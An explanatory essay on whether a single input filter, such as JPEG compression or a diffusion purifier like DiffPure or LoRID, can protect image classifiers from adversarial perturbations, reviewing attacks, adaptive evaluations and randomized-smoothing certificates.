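# Can one input filter protect any AI model from adversarial inputs?

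## What the claim says and the terms it needs

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a machine-learning model make a mistake. Researchers have studied these perturbations for more than a decade, mostly on image classifiers. Some defences retrain the model, while others leave it unchanged and use a filter, which is anything that alters every input before it reaches the model. JPEG compression is one example. Another is a purifier, which uses a trained generative model to rebuild a clean version of the input. The generative model is now usually a diffusion model, the kind behind many image generators.

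Because an input filter runs before the model, researchers and institutions often present it as a general defense that could protect many systems. But "general" can mean at least five different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

### One altered photograph

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph of a panda and shifted its pixel values up or down by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, then labelled the panda a gibbon. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review of the field, reprints the picture and calls the change "unnoticeable".

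Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes are enough by starting with a model that computes a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose it has n input values and its weights have average size m. If an attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by εmn. Each value changes by only ε, but the change in the sum grows with n, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

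An experiment must limit how much an attacker can change an input. Two measures of the change, or perturbation, are common. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm allowed. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, typical L-infinity budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

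The norms permit quite different attacks. Changing every value of that 224-by-224 image by 4/255 gives an L2 length of about 6.1. An attacker with an L2 budget of 6.1 could instead switch 37 values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest of the image unchanged. So robust accuracy, the share of attacked inputs that a system still gets right, is meaningful only for a specified attack, norm and budget.

### FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

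The panda came from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output for x moves away from the right label y, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The gradient ∇ₓL shows which direction to change each pixel to raise the loss, and FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find the best possible perturbation. A defense that withstands FGSM may therefore still fail against stronger attacks.

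Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller size α, recomputing the gradient at each new point and projecting the result back into the allowed set if it falls outside. The version in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) also restarts from random points. Mądry and colleagues tried 100,000 starting points for each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

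That was somewhat optimistic about PGD as people ran it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures to the fixed step size and the usual loss function. When a model is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss can round to zero, so the attack stalls and the model looks robust. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in a row with nothing for the user to tune: two versions of PGD that set their own step size and use different losses, the gradient-based attack FAB, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the model, up to 5,000 times. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models it fell by more than 10%. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as "the minimal test for any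 new defense" and said explicitly that it was not a definitive one.

### Changing the model or changing the input

Adversarial training puts these attacks to work during training. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part finds the worst perturbation δ for the current model, and the outer part adjusts the parameters so that even this perturbation does little harm. An early version by Goodfellow and colleagues cut a digit classifier's error on FGSM inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy against the strongest attack in their tests. In 2020 Croce and Hein still counted adversarial training among the few approaches that nobody had defeated. But the protection is in the model's own parameters θ, so anyone with a second model has to train that one too, which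 takes a lot of computation.

A filter g processes the input before it reaches the base model f, which does the actual task, and leaves the model's parameters θ unchanged. The defended system computes f(g(x)) instead of f(x). In plug-in use, the operator puts g in front of a base model that was not trained on filtered inputs. In co-trained use, the operator trains f on inputs filtered by g, which gives up some of the filter's convenience.

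The notation also distinguishes two kinds of attack. A filter-unaware attack chooses δ to maximise the loss of f(x + δ), ignoring g, and the perturbed input then goes through the filter. An adaptive attack chooses δ to maximise the loss of f(g(x + δ)). Running PGD or AutoAttack on the base model and then switching the filter on is a filter-unaware test, however strong the attack is otherwise.

### Five things "general" can mean

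1. Attachment: f(g(x)) is a working system for any base model f of the right input format.
2. Clean accuracy: on unattacked inputs, f(g(x)) is right about as often as f(x). The shortfall, in percentage points, is the clean cost.
3. Repair across models: for many different architectures f, the system recovers the right answer from inputs that carry a filter-unaware perturbation.
4. Adaptive robustness: the system still gives the right answer when the attacker designs the perturbation against f and g together.
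5. Carry-over: all this holds for tasks other than the one the filter's makers tested, and for other kinds of input, such as text or sound.

Attaching a filter g to a classifier f is almost trivial, because g only has to return data in a format that f accepts. Any function from images to images of the same size will do, even a useless one. For example, a filter that returns its input unchanged attaches to every classifier and doesn't reduce accuracy, but it doesn't remove any perturbations. A filter that replaces every image with the same grey square also attaches to every classifier. No perturbation can then change the system's output, but the output is the same for every image. Real filters fall between these two extremes. They discard part of the image to try to remove the perturbation with it, and whether f can still classify the image correctly without that part depends on f.

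*Dashed Line Defense* (2026), a paper on plug-and-play defences, notes that preprocessing can reduce accuracy on benign inputs because the model's output for the filtered input may differ from its output for the original. The size of the drop varies by model. *MissClick* (2026) applied JPEG compression at quality 75 to two models that take a screenshot and return the coordinates to click. Accuracy on clean inputs fell by 4.95 points for OS-Atlas and 0.79 for UGround. The filter also reduced the success rate of attacks aimed at causing any wrong click, from 75.07% to less than 21% for OS-Atlas and from 72.93% to less than 17% for UGround. These attacks were not designed to get past the filter, and *MissClick* draws no conclusion about adaptive attacks, which are.

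A filter that repairs attacked images for one model can also fail on another. Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026), in *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, tested six simple filters that they note are widely recommended as model-agnostic. They attacked three classifiers with FGSM on 500 images, again without adapting the attack to the filter. The best filter for ResNet50, which cuts the image to 4 bits per value, restored the right label on 52.23% of attacked images for that model, 16.30% for MobileNetV2 and 0.20% for EfficientNetB0, though I would not rely on the last figure.

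The image-similarity score for EfficientNetB0 did not change, whatever the filter did. Mukta and colleagues attribute this to the model's internal rescaling of inputs, which may also have distorted its recovery rate. The gap between the other two classifiers does not depend on EfficientNetB0's results.

### Who makes which claim

Das (2017) uses the phrase "model agnostic defense" in *Defending AI with JPEG Compression*, a 12 December post from a Georgia Tech and Intel research centre. Das presents JPEG compression as a way to destroy perturbations without changing network architectures that already work well.

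Dasgupta and Gupta (2022) list requirements for such a defence in *Dual-filtering (DF) schemes for learning systems to prevent adversarial attacks*. It "should not need to update if ML changes", for instance from one network architecture to another, and it should support images, audio and text. It should also not reduce accuracy, and it should withstand adaptive attacks. A patent application, *System for Dual-Filtering for Learning Systems to Prevent Adversarial Attacks* (2021), gives a plain example of attachment when it describes the software as "a wrapper to any existing ML-based decision support system".

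In a post from the Swedish research institute RISE, the doctoral student Jia Fu contrasts adversarial training with a "plug-in" approach that cleans the input before it reaches the model. Fu presents DiffCAP, a diffusion purifier for vision-language models (systems that take in both images and text). The paper behind it, *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), adds that purification preserves the model's performance on benign inputs.

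The broadest version of the claim is in *New AI defense method shields models from adversarial attacks*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory press release of 5 March 2025 about a purifier called LoRID. The release says robust purification can enhance security "wherever neural network or machine learning applications are applied".

| Source | Attachment | Clean accuracy | Repair across models | Adaptive robustness | Carry-over |
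| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Das | claimed | claimed for retrained networks | implied by "model agnostic" | not addressed | not addressed |
| Dasgupta and Gupta | claimed | a goal | a goal, by rejecting attacked inputs | claimed | a goal: image, audio, text |
| RISE, with Fu and colleagues | claimed | claimed | claimed for vision-language models | claimed | several visual tasks; text and audio are future work |
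| Los Alamos National Laboratory | implied | claimed in general terms | claimed for a range of vision models | claimed for "white-box" attacks | claimed for machine learning at large |

The tests are narrower than the table suggests. Das used FGSM and DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. Compression alone reduced the attacks' success, but the best results and the gain in accuracy on benign images came from an ensemble of networks that Das had retrained on JPEG images of various qualities. This is co-trained use, so it is weak evidence of what happens when someone puts JPEG in front of a model they cannot retrain.

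Dasgupta and Gupta argue that because their filters need no access to the model, the same defence can be used when a ResNet is replaced by a VGG network, or a support vector machine by a random forest. This shows that the filters can be attached to different models. They also limit the argument to a specific dataset, and their experiments use only images. Other work from Memphis uses similarly broad terms. *A Robust Framework for Adaptive Selection of Filter Ensembles* describes its framework as "cross-domain supported", and Roy and Dasgupta (2024), in *Defending Learning Systems Against Mean-Shift Perturbations*, refer to "a universal defense". Here "universal" refers to the variety of attacks, and they validate the defence on three image datasets.

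Fu and colleagues have broader evidence, from three vision-language models and six datasets, on captioning, question answering and classification. Their filter is less independent of the model than "plug-in" suggests. It adds noise to an image until an image encoder, which may be the protected model's own, produces nearly the same representation twice in a row. They set the threshold for "nearly the same" using pairs of clean and attacked images. A new base model may therefore need a new encoder and a new calibration.

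The Los Alamos release defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the AI model, but does not specify whether that includes the filter. It names only image datasets. The underlying paper, *LoRID* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2024), reports results for a WideResNet-28-10 classifier under white-box AutoAttack with L-infinity budgets. On CIFAR-10, at 8/255, the system correctly classified 84.20% of clean images and 54.14% of attacked ones. On ImageNet, at 4/255, it correctly classified 73.98% and 56.54%. Accuracy on attacked images was about 7 and 12 points higher, respectively, than with the older diffusion purifier in the same comparison, but the system still mislabeled more than 40% of attacked images on each dataset.

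## Why a filter might remove attacks without knowing the model

An attacker computes a perturbation from the gradients of one base model f, and a general filter g has to undo it without access to f. This can work only if perturbations share some property that does not depend on f. Researchers have proposed three such properties: perturbations make an image unnatural, they exploit features many models rely on, and they are small enough for added noise to mask.

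### Attacked images as unnatural images

Very few of the possible ways to fill a grid with pixel values look like photographs. The thin region that natural images occupy is called the data manifold. An attacker who follows the gradient of the model f has no reason to stay on the manifold, so the perturbed image should end up slightly off it. A generative model trained only on clean images learns roughly where the manifold lies and can move the image back to a nearby point on it. This procedure doesn't use f. *Fragile by Design* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes purification in these terms and adds that it works regardless of the architecture of the model behind it.

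Two purifiers from 2018 put the idea into practice. PixelDefend used an autoregressive model, which predicts each pixel from those before it, and adjusted pixels to make the whole image more probable. Defense-GAN used a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator learns to produce realistic images. It searched the generator's outputs for the image closest to the input and passed that image to the classifier instead.

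But a natural image can still be an image of the wrong thing. An attacked photo of a cat may sit near the boundary between cats and dogs, and the nearest natural image may be a dog. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *NADD* with a data distribution that has two peaks, at 1 and −1. A sample that starts at one peak can end up at the other after purification, an error they call purification error. A model of the data alone has no labels, so it can't detect the switch.

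The data model is also a trained network, and an attacker can exploit its mistakes. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, compared older purifiers under BPDA+EOT, an attack that approximates the filter's gradient where the true one is hard to get and averages over the filter's random choices. PixelDefend had 95% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images but only 9% on attacked ones. On attacked face photographs, an eyeglasses classifier had 10.80% accuracy with a GAN filter that searches for a matching image, as Defense-GAN does, and 90.63% with a diffusion purifier. The off-manifold argument applies equally to both filters, so it cannot explain the gap.

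### Features that many models share

Perturbations computed on one model often fool others, even ones with a different architecture. In the best-known explanation, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that images contain non-robust features, patterns that really correlate with the label but that a tiny change can reverse. People don't notice them, but a classifier trained for accuracy will use them.

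Ilyas and colleagues perturbed training images towards a wrong class, labelled them as that class and trained a new classifier on them. The labels looked wrong to people, yet the classifier did far better than chance on ordinary test images. The perturbations must have carried real information about the classes that a second model could learn. If many models learn the same non-robust features, a filter that erases those features should help all of them.

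But non-robust features are useful, so a base model that relies on them will lose accuracy on clean images when the filter removes them, unless someone retrains it on filtered images. The overlap between models is also only partial. An attacker who has f can exploit features specific to f, and a filter aimed at the shared ones may miss them. The 4-bit filter that Mukta and colleagues tested repaired about three times as many attacked images for ResNet50 as for MobileNetV2. That difference would be surprising if both models had failed for the same reason.

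This explanation is also in tension with the off-manifold one. If a perturbation consists of patterns that occur in natural images, a model of natural images is less able to detect it. Both explanations can be true, because faint gibbon features on an obvious panda are an unlikely combination even if each part is natural. But the filter then needs a very good model of which features occur together, and a simple smoothing filter has none.

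In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) put the same diffusion purifier in front of five CIFAR-10 classifiers (four convolutional networks and a vision transformer) and attacked them with an L2 budget of 0.5. Robust accuracy ranged only from 66.89% to 70.31%, which is some evidence that one purifier can help several architectures. This result fits the shared-features account, but it would also fit a filter that erases any faint pattern, shared or not.

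### Filters that need no training

The simplest filters rely on a crude version of the off-manifold argument: natural images are mostly smooth, and perturbations are mostly fine-grained.

- JPEG compression splits an image into small blocks, describes each as a mixture of coarse and fine wave patterns, and rounds the fine ones most heavily.
- Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood.
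- A median filter takes the middle value of the neighbourhood, so an isolated odd pixel disappears while an edge survives.
- Bit-depth reduction rounds every value to one of a smaller number of levels.
- Resizing shrinks the image and enlarges it again, which merges fine detail.

Chen and colleagues found such filters effective against perturbations that people add to their own photos to stop DreamBooth, a method for fine-tuning an image generator on a few pictures of a person, from learning their face. The setting is unusual because the person running the filter is the one the perturbation is meant to stop. The simple version applied a bilateral filter several times, which averages only neighbouring pixels of similar value so that edges stay sharp. It then applied a guided filter, which uses the original image to restore structure. They also tried diffusion purifiers. None of the four protection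 methods they tested kept its effect after purification.

Their explanation is that the perturbations change pixels abruptly and don't follow the structure of the picture, so smoothing removes them. Many of these perturbations were visible as stripes, which makes this an easy case. One method had concentrated its changes in high-frequency regions to make them harder to remove. These changes resisted purification better, but the method gave poor protection even before filtering.

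Some simple filters weaken a perturbation less than they appear to. Reducing an image to 4 bits per value leaves 16 levels, spaced 17/255 apart. A shift of 8/255 is less than half that spacing, but if pixel values are spread evenly between the levels, it pushes 8 out of every 17 pixels across a rounding boundary, and each of those moves by the full 17/255. The other 9 don't change, so the average shift is still 8/255. For the weighted-sum model that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain adversarial examples, rounding would on average remove none of the perturbation. It does scatter the perturbation, which may be enough to disrupt an attack tuned to one real network.

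### Diffusion purification step by step

A diffusion model learns to predict the Gaussian noise added in known amounts to clean images. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise a little at a time. A purifier starts this process partway through. Nie and colleagues' version, DiffPure, has three steps.

1. Add noise to the input up to a chosen level t*, on a scale from 0 (no noise) to 1 (essentially pure noise). The noisy image is x(t*) = √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · z, where x′ is the possibly attacked input, z is fresh Gaussian noise and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* rises.
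2. Run the denoiser from t* back to 0. DiffPure moves in steps of 0.001, so t* = 0.1 takes 100 of them. At each step the network estimates which direction would make the noisy image more probable, moves it slightly that way and adds a little new noise.
3. Pass the result to the base model.

The first two steps don't involve the classifier, but they do depend on the kind of image. Nie and colleagues used separate diffusion models for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the face photographs, so DiffPure is general across classifiers of a given kind of image, but not across kinds of image.

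At t* = 0 the filter adds no noise and returns its input unchanged. A little noise mostly disturbs fine local structure, where Nie and colleagues expect the perturbation to be. Too much noise makes the object hard to recognise, and the denoiser fills in something plausible that may belong to another class. On CIFAR-10, raising t* from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.03% to 89.02% and raised accuracy under the BPDA+EOT attack from 77.43% to 81.40%. Beyond some point, accuracy under attack falls too. The best t* ranged from 0.075 to 0.15 depending on the attack, so choosing it well requires some idea of which perturbations to expect.

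*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), by Lee and Kim, describes the same trade-off and states the assumption behind it, that one can treat the adversarial signal as noise. This is only partly true, because Gaussian noise points in a random direction, while an attacker chooses the direction to which the model is most sensitive.

DiffPure works well against attacks designed without the filter in mind. AutoAttack reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier to 0% accuracy at 8/255. With DiffPure in front, the system classified 89.58% of the same attacked images correctly, about the same as its accuracy on clean ones. On ImageNet, at 4/255, DiffPure raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 0% to 67.01%, compared with 67.79% on clean images. When Nie and colleagues attacked the filter and classifier together, accuracy was 70.64% on CIFAR-10 and 40.93% on ImageNet, and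 later re-evaluations lowered the CIFAR-10 result further. An explanation of DiffPure has to account for both the near-complete recovery from attacks on the classifier alone and the much weaker protection when the filter is attacked too.

### How much the added noise can hide

Nie and colleagues' own explanation starts from a theorem. Let p be the distribution of clean images and q the distribution of attacked ones, and let p_t and q_t be the same distributions after noise up to level t. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D_KL, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. The theorem gives its rate of change:

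d/dt D_KL(p_t ‖ q_t) = −½ g(t)² D_F(p_t ‖ q_t)

Here g(t) sets how fast noise enters (it is not the filter g). D_F is the Fisher divergence, an average squared difference between the slopes of the two log-densities. It cannot be negative, so the gap between clean and attacked images shrinks as noise increases, whatever the attack or base model. Nie and colleagues conclude that noise "washes out" the perturbation.

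The theorem is correct, but it implies less about classification than this suggests. It holds for any two distributions, including clean images of cats and clean images of dogs, so the noise that brings attacked images closer to clean ones also brings the classes closer to each other. The theorem also compares whole populations rather than individual images. If cats and dogs were equally common and an attacker could turn every cat into a dog and every dog into a cat, the attacked population would be identical to the clean one. The KL divergence would be zero before any noise was added, yet every label would be wrong. No small perturbation does that, but the example shows that the KL divergence doesn't measure whether a particular image gets its label back. Nguyen and colleagues likewise object that the theorem does not guarantee that the purified image belongs to the original class.

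It also doesn't specify how much noise is enough, though this is easy to calculate for a single image. If all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, scaled from 0 to 1, change by 8/255, the perturbation has an L2 length of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. Adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation s to the clean and attacked images gives two Gaussian distributions of possible images, with centres 1.74 apart. The KL divergence between two Gaussians of equal spread is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2s², a formula that *CLIPure* (2025) uses in its analysis of purification.

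Total variation distance is easier to interpret. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, so it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for ones that never overlap. Here it equals 2Φ(1.74/(2s)) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The perturbation cannot lower the chance of a right answer by more than this distance, whatever denoiser and classifier come afterwards, provided the attacker doesn't know the noise in advance.

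| Noise s (pixels from 0 to 1) | KL divergence | Total variation distance | Best possible rate of telling the two apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.17 | 52 | above 0.999999 | above 99.9999% |
| 0.25 | 24 | 0.9995 | 99.97% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.62 | 81% |
| 7 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 55% |

The first row is roughly DiffPure's setting for CIFAR-10. With the usual constants for this type of diffusion model (a noise rate that rises from 0.1 to 20, and pixels the model rescales to run from −1 to 1), t* = 0.1 gives an s of about 0.17. ImageNet's t* = 0.15 gives about 0.26, but the perturbation there is longer, about 6.1 for a 224-by-224 image at 4/255, so the two noisy versions are even easier to distinguish. On CIFAR-10, s would have to be about 7 for noise alone to limit the possible drop in accuracy to 10 points, and nobody could recognise the picture with that much noise. Randomized smoothing, which averages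 predictions over many noisy copies, gets its guarantees from the same comparison of two Gaussians.

Noise at s = 0.17 nearly washes out a change of 8/255 to a single pixel. Someone shown only that noisy pixel could tell whether it had been changed about 54% of the time. But with all 3,072 pixels, the evidence adds up and the answer becomes almost certain. The perturbation works against a classifier because its many small changes add up in the same way.

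So noise alone cannot explain why DiffPure repairs nearly every image in the filter-unaware test. Nearly all the evidence of the attack is still in the noisy image, so the denoiser must be removing it, plausibly because it has learned to reconstruct natural images and not faint patterns tuned to another network. This is the off-manifold argument again, with the noise helping by disrupting the pattern. But an attacker who knows about the denoiser can look for a pattern that it keeps, and at this noise level the table's bound rules out almost no such attacks.

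Nie and colleagues' second theorem concerns individual images. It bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean one by the length of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with t*. The bound is lowest at t* = 0, where it equals the length of the perturbation. It explains why too much noise is harmful, but it doesn't show that purification brings an image closer to the clean one. With the constants above, it allows a purified CIFAR-10 image to be more than 13 units from the clean image, even though the attack moved the image by 1.74 units.

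*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) distinguishes two explanations that people often confuse. In "clean image attraction", each purified image moves closer to its own clean original, which would help any base model that tolerates small changes. In "distribution alignment", purified images as a group come to resemble clean images as a group, which may not help at all, as the cats and dogs example shows.

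### LoRID's short loops

LoRID, the Los Alamos purifier, adds noise in small doses to limit the damage to the image. DiffPure runs the diffusion process to t* once and then denoises, while LoRID runs it a short way, denoises, and repeats. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification from Random Noise* (2022) had already extended the KL theorem to repeated runs, with the divergence falling as the number of runs grows. Zollicoffer and colleagues added a bound on the damage to the image. Even a perfect denoiser makes some average error at a given noise level, so they bound the total error by the number of loops times the error per loop, plus the length of the perturbation.

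They illustrate this with Gaussian data and a standard noise schedule that starts slowly. On that schedule, one pass of 200 steps has an unavoidable error of about 0.34 in normalised units, while ten passes of 20 steps have a total of about 0.06. Both use 200 denoising steps, but the short passes do less damage because they add less noise, and the unavoidable error in this example equals the variance of the added noise. The perturbation's length appears unchanged in both bounds. So, as with Nie and colleagues' second theorem, the mathematics shows how to limit harm to the image, but the removal of the attack has to be tested by experiment.

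LoRID's other component, Tucker decomposition, runs before the diffusion loops. It treats the image as a multi-dimensional array and breaks it into a small core array and a set of matrices. Rebuilding the image from only the main components discards detail that doesn't fit its overall pattern. The decomposition takes a lot of computation for large images, so Zollicoffer and colleagues left it out for large datasets.

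| Test | Attacker knows the filter | Loops × steps | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | no | 5 × 39 | 90.41% | 88.39% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | yes | 24 × 20 | 84.20% | 54.14% or 59.14% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | no | 4 × 39 | 90.34% | 89.69% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | yes | 30 × 15 | 85.4% | 77.9% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | yes, with approximate gradients | 30 × 5 | 73.98% | 56.54% |
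| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 32/255 | no | 12 × 49 | 89.20% | 69.87% |
| The same, with Tucker decomposition | no | 9 × 48 | 88.35% | 78.04% |

All these results are for a WideResNet-28-10 classifier. The preprint describes its tests against attackers unaware of the filter as "black-box", while the 2025 abstract by Zollicoffer and colleagues uses "grey-box". The preprint gives 54.14% in its opening table but 59.14% in the detailed one. The 12.26-point improvement claimed in its text matches the 59.14% figure. For ImageNet, the attack is listed as AutoAttack in the text but as PGD with gradients averaged over random draws in the table.

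The loop settings change from row to row. The version tested against an attacker who knows the filter is about 6 points less accurate on clean images than the version with 90.41% clean accuracy, and an operator has to pick one of them. LoRID attaches to any image classifier, but Zollicoffer and colleagues chose its settings by checking the classifier's accuracy on clean data, and they used different settings for a larger WideResNet.

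In tests where the attacker did not know about the filter, Tucker decomposition made no useful difference at 8/255 (88.12% with it, 88.39% without) and helped by about 8 points at 32/255.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that existing purifiers use too little noise. Their method uses more, while steering the result to stay within a ring-shaped region around the original image. They report 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255 and call it a record. LoRID's 56.54% is higher, but the attacks differ, so I would not rank the two on these numbers.

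### Whether randomness does most of the work

DiffPure draws new random noise at the start and again at every denoising step, so it never processes an image the same way twice. When Nie and colleagues replaced the random denoising process with a deterministic one, clean accuracy rose slightly, from 89.02% to 90.79%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. Both versions added the same amount of noise at the start, so the KL theorem applies equally to both and cannot explain the difference. *Purify++* (2023) later tuned the strength of the randomness and reported a significant improvement from doing so.

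Liu and colleagues argued that randomness is the main source of a diffusion purifier's robustness. An ordinary white-box attacker knows the networks but not the noise the system will draw, so the attack averages gradients over many possible draws. When Liu and colleagues gave the attacker all of the actual noise, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell from 47.27% to 16.80%. It fell to 45.41% when the attacker knew only the initial noise, and to 35.25% when the attacker knew only the noise in the denoising steps.

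The system added all of its noise and ran its denoiser in every case, and only the attacker's knowledge changed. If the purifier had mainly been removing perturbations, that knowledge should have mattered much less. Liu and colleagues conclude that a purifier largely hides the most effective direction of attack and that its ability to remove perturbations can be weak. The calculation with total variation distance also supports this, because once the attacker knows the noise, no randomness remains and the bound no longer applies.

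The 16.80% result helps diagnose the defense but doesn't predict how it would perform in practice, because real attackers rarely know the random numbers, though Liu and colleagues point out that a leaked seed would reveal them. The protection may also be real rather than an illusion caused by poor gradients. In another test, they gave the attacker 128 known sets of noise and asked for one perturbation that worked against all of them. It raised the classifier's loss much less than a perturbation made for a single known set, which suggests that different sets of noise expose different weaknesses. But the test used FGSM, a one-step attack, and a stronger attack might have found a perturbation that worked better across all 128 sets.

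*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It reports that DiffPure with a single fixed noise pattern kept 76% of its robustness (67%, compared with 88% for the random version) and attributes most of the defence to the denoiser. The two results are hard to compare. The 88% starting point is far above Liu and colleagues' 47.27%, which suggests a much weaker attack, against which the denoiser may well be enough. The 2023 experiment also fixed only the noise added at the start. In Liu and colleagues' test, letting the attacker know only that noise lowered the purifier's robustness by less than 2 points.

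I find Liu and colleagues' account more convincing when attackers know the filter, and the denoiser-based account more convincing when they don't. A further result supports this view. When Liu and colleagues trained the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations as well as Gaussian noise, DiffPure's robust accuracy rose from 55.96% to 62.11%, so the original denoiser had been missing something it could be trained to remove. They needed a classifier to generate those perturbations, which makes the filter a little less independent.

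Random noise can be added to any model's input, because drawing the noise requires no knowledge of the model. But an attacker can exploit the randomness by submitting the same image repeatedly. If a system classifies an attacked image correctly on 90% of its random draws, an attacker who can submit that image 20 times has about an 88% chance of getting at least one error.

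## Guarantees that hold for any classifier behind the filter

An attacker can get past a randomized filter by trying repeatedly, because each answer depends on a single random draw. Voting over many draws removes most of that weakness. With Gaussian noise, the margin of the vote also gives a certificate, a proof that no perturbation within a stated size changes the prediction on a given input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the bound that later methods rely on. Its theorem "assumes nothing about f", the base model, so it holds for any classifier. It also covers adaptive attackers, even if they know everything except the noise the system will draw. Neither DiffPure nor LoRID has such a guarantee.

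### From a vote to a radius

Let s be the standard deviation of the noise. The smoothed classifier returns whichever class f gives most often to noisy copies of the input. Nobody can compute those frequencies exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the input and note the most common class, A.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for A.
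3. From the count, compute p_A, a lower bound on the true probability that f answers A. The bound holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. The other classes share at most 1 − p_A between them, so the runner-up cannot have more than that. If p_A is above one half, return A with the certified L2 radius R = s · Φ⁻¹(p_A). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. With s = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28 and R is about 0.64.

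To see why, suppose an attacker shifts the input by δ. The cloud of noisy copies shifts with it but still overlaps the original cloud. We know only that f answers A on at least 90% of the original cloud. In the worst case, all of f's other answers lie where the shift raises the cloud's density by the largest factor, beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. f then answers A on a fraction Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/s) of the shifted cloud. This fraction is 61% for a perturbation of length 0.5, so A is still the majority answer. It falls to 50% at length 0.64, which is the limit of the guarantee.

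Cohen and colleagues also proved that this radius is the best possible. For any longer perturbation, some classifier with the same vote shares would change its answer. Guaranteeing a larger radius therefore requires knowing more about f than its vote shares, which makes the method less general.

Certifying a larger radius also requires many more copies. With s = 0.5, covering the full 8/255 perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image (L2 length 1.74) requires a p_A of about 0.99975. If all n copies vote for A, the 99.9% lower confidence bound on p_A is 0.001^(1/n), which reaches 0.99975 at roughly 27,000 copies. If one copy votes for another class, more than 36,000 are needed. With 100,000 copies all voting for A, the certified radius is still only about 3.8 times s.

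### Why ordinary classifiers get small certificates

The theorem holds for every classifier, but the radius it guarantees may be too small to be useful. Heavy Gaussian noise produces images unlike those an ordinary classifier was trained on, so the classifier's votes are spread across different classes.

In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) applied smoothing directly to a normally trained ResNet-50. Its certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 was only 4%, meaning that the smoothed system classified 4% of test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. On CIFAR-10, a normally trained ResNet-110 classified about 10% of clean images correctly after they added the noise, about the same as guessing among the ten classes.

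Cohen and colleagues avoided the problem by training their base classifier on noisy images. They certified 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at 3.0. Because this method trains the classifier to handle the noise, it gives little help to someone who can't retrain the model.

### A denoiser in front of an unmodified classifier

Salman and colleagues put a trained denoiser D in front of the classifier f. The system adds Gaussian noise to copies of the input, denoises and classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. The theorem holds for any base classifier, including f(D(x)), so the certificate needs no new proof. The denoiser's task is also easier than a purifier's, because it has to remove only the noise the system added, whose strength is known, and not the adversarial perturbation.

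They compared two objectives for training the denoiser. One minimises the squared difference between the denoiser's output and the clean image. The other, which they call the stability objective, trains the denoiser so that the classifier gives the denoised image the same label as the clean one. Denoisers trained for stability left strange artifacts in the images but produced better certificates, so the filter that worked best was partly fitted to a classifier.

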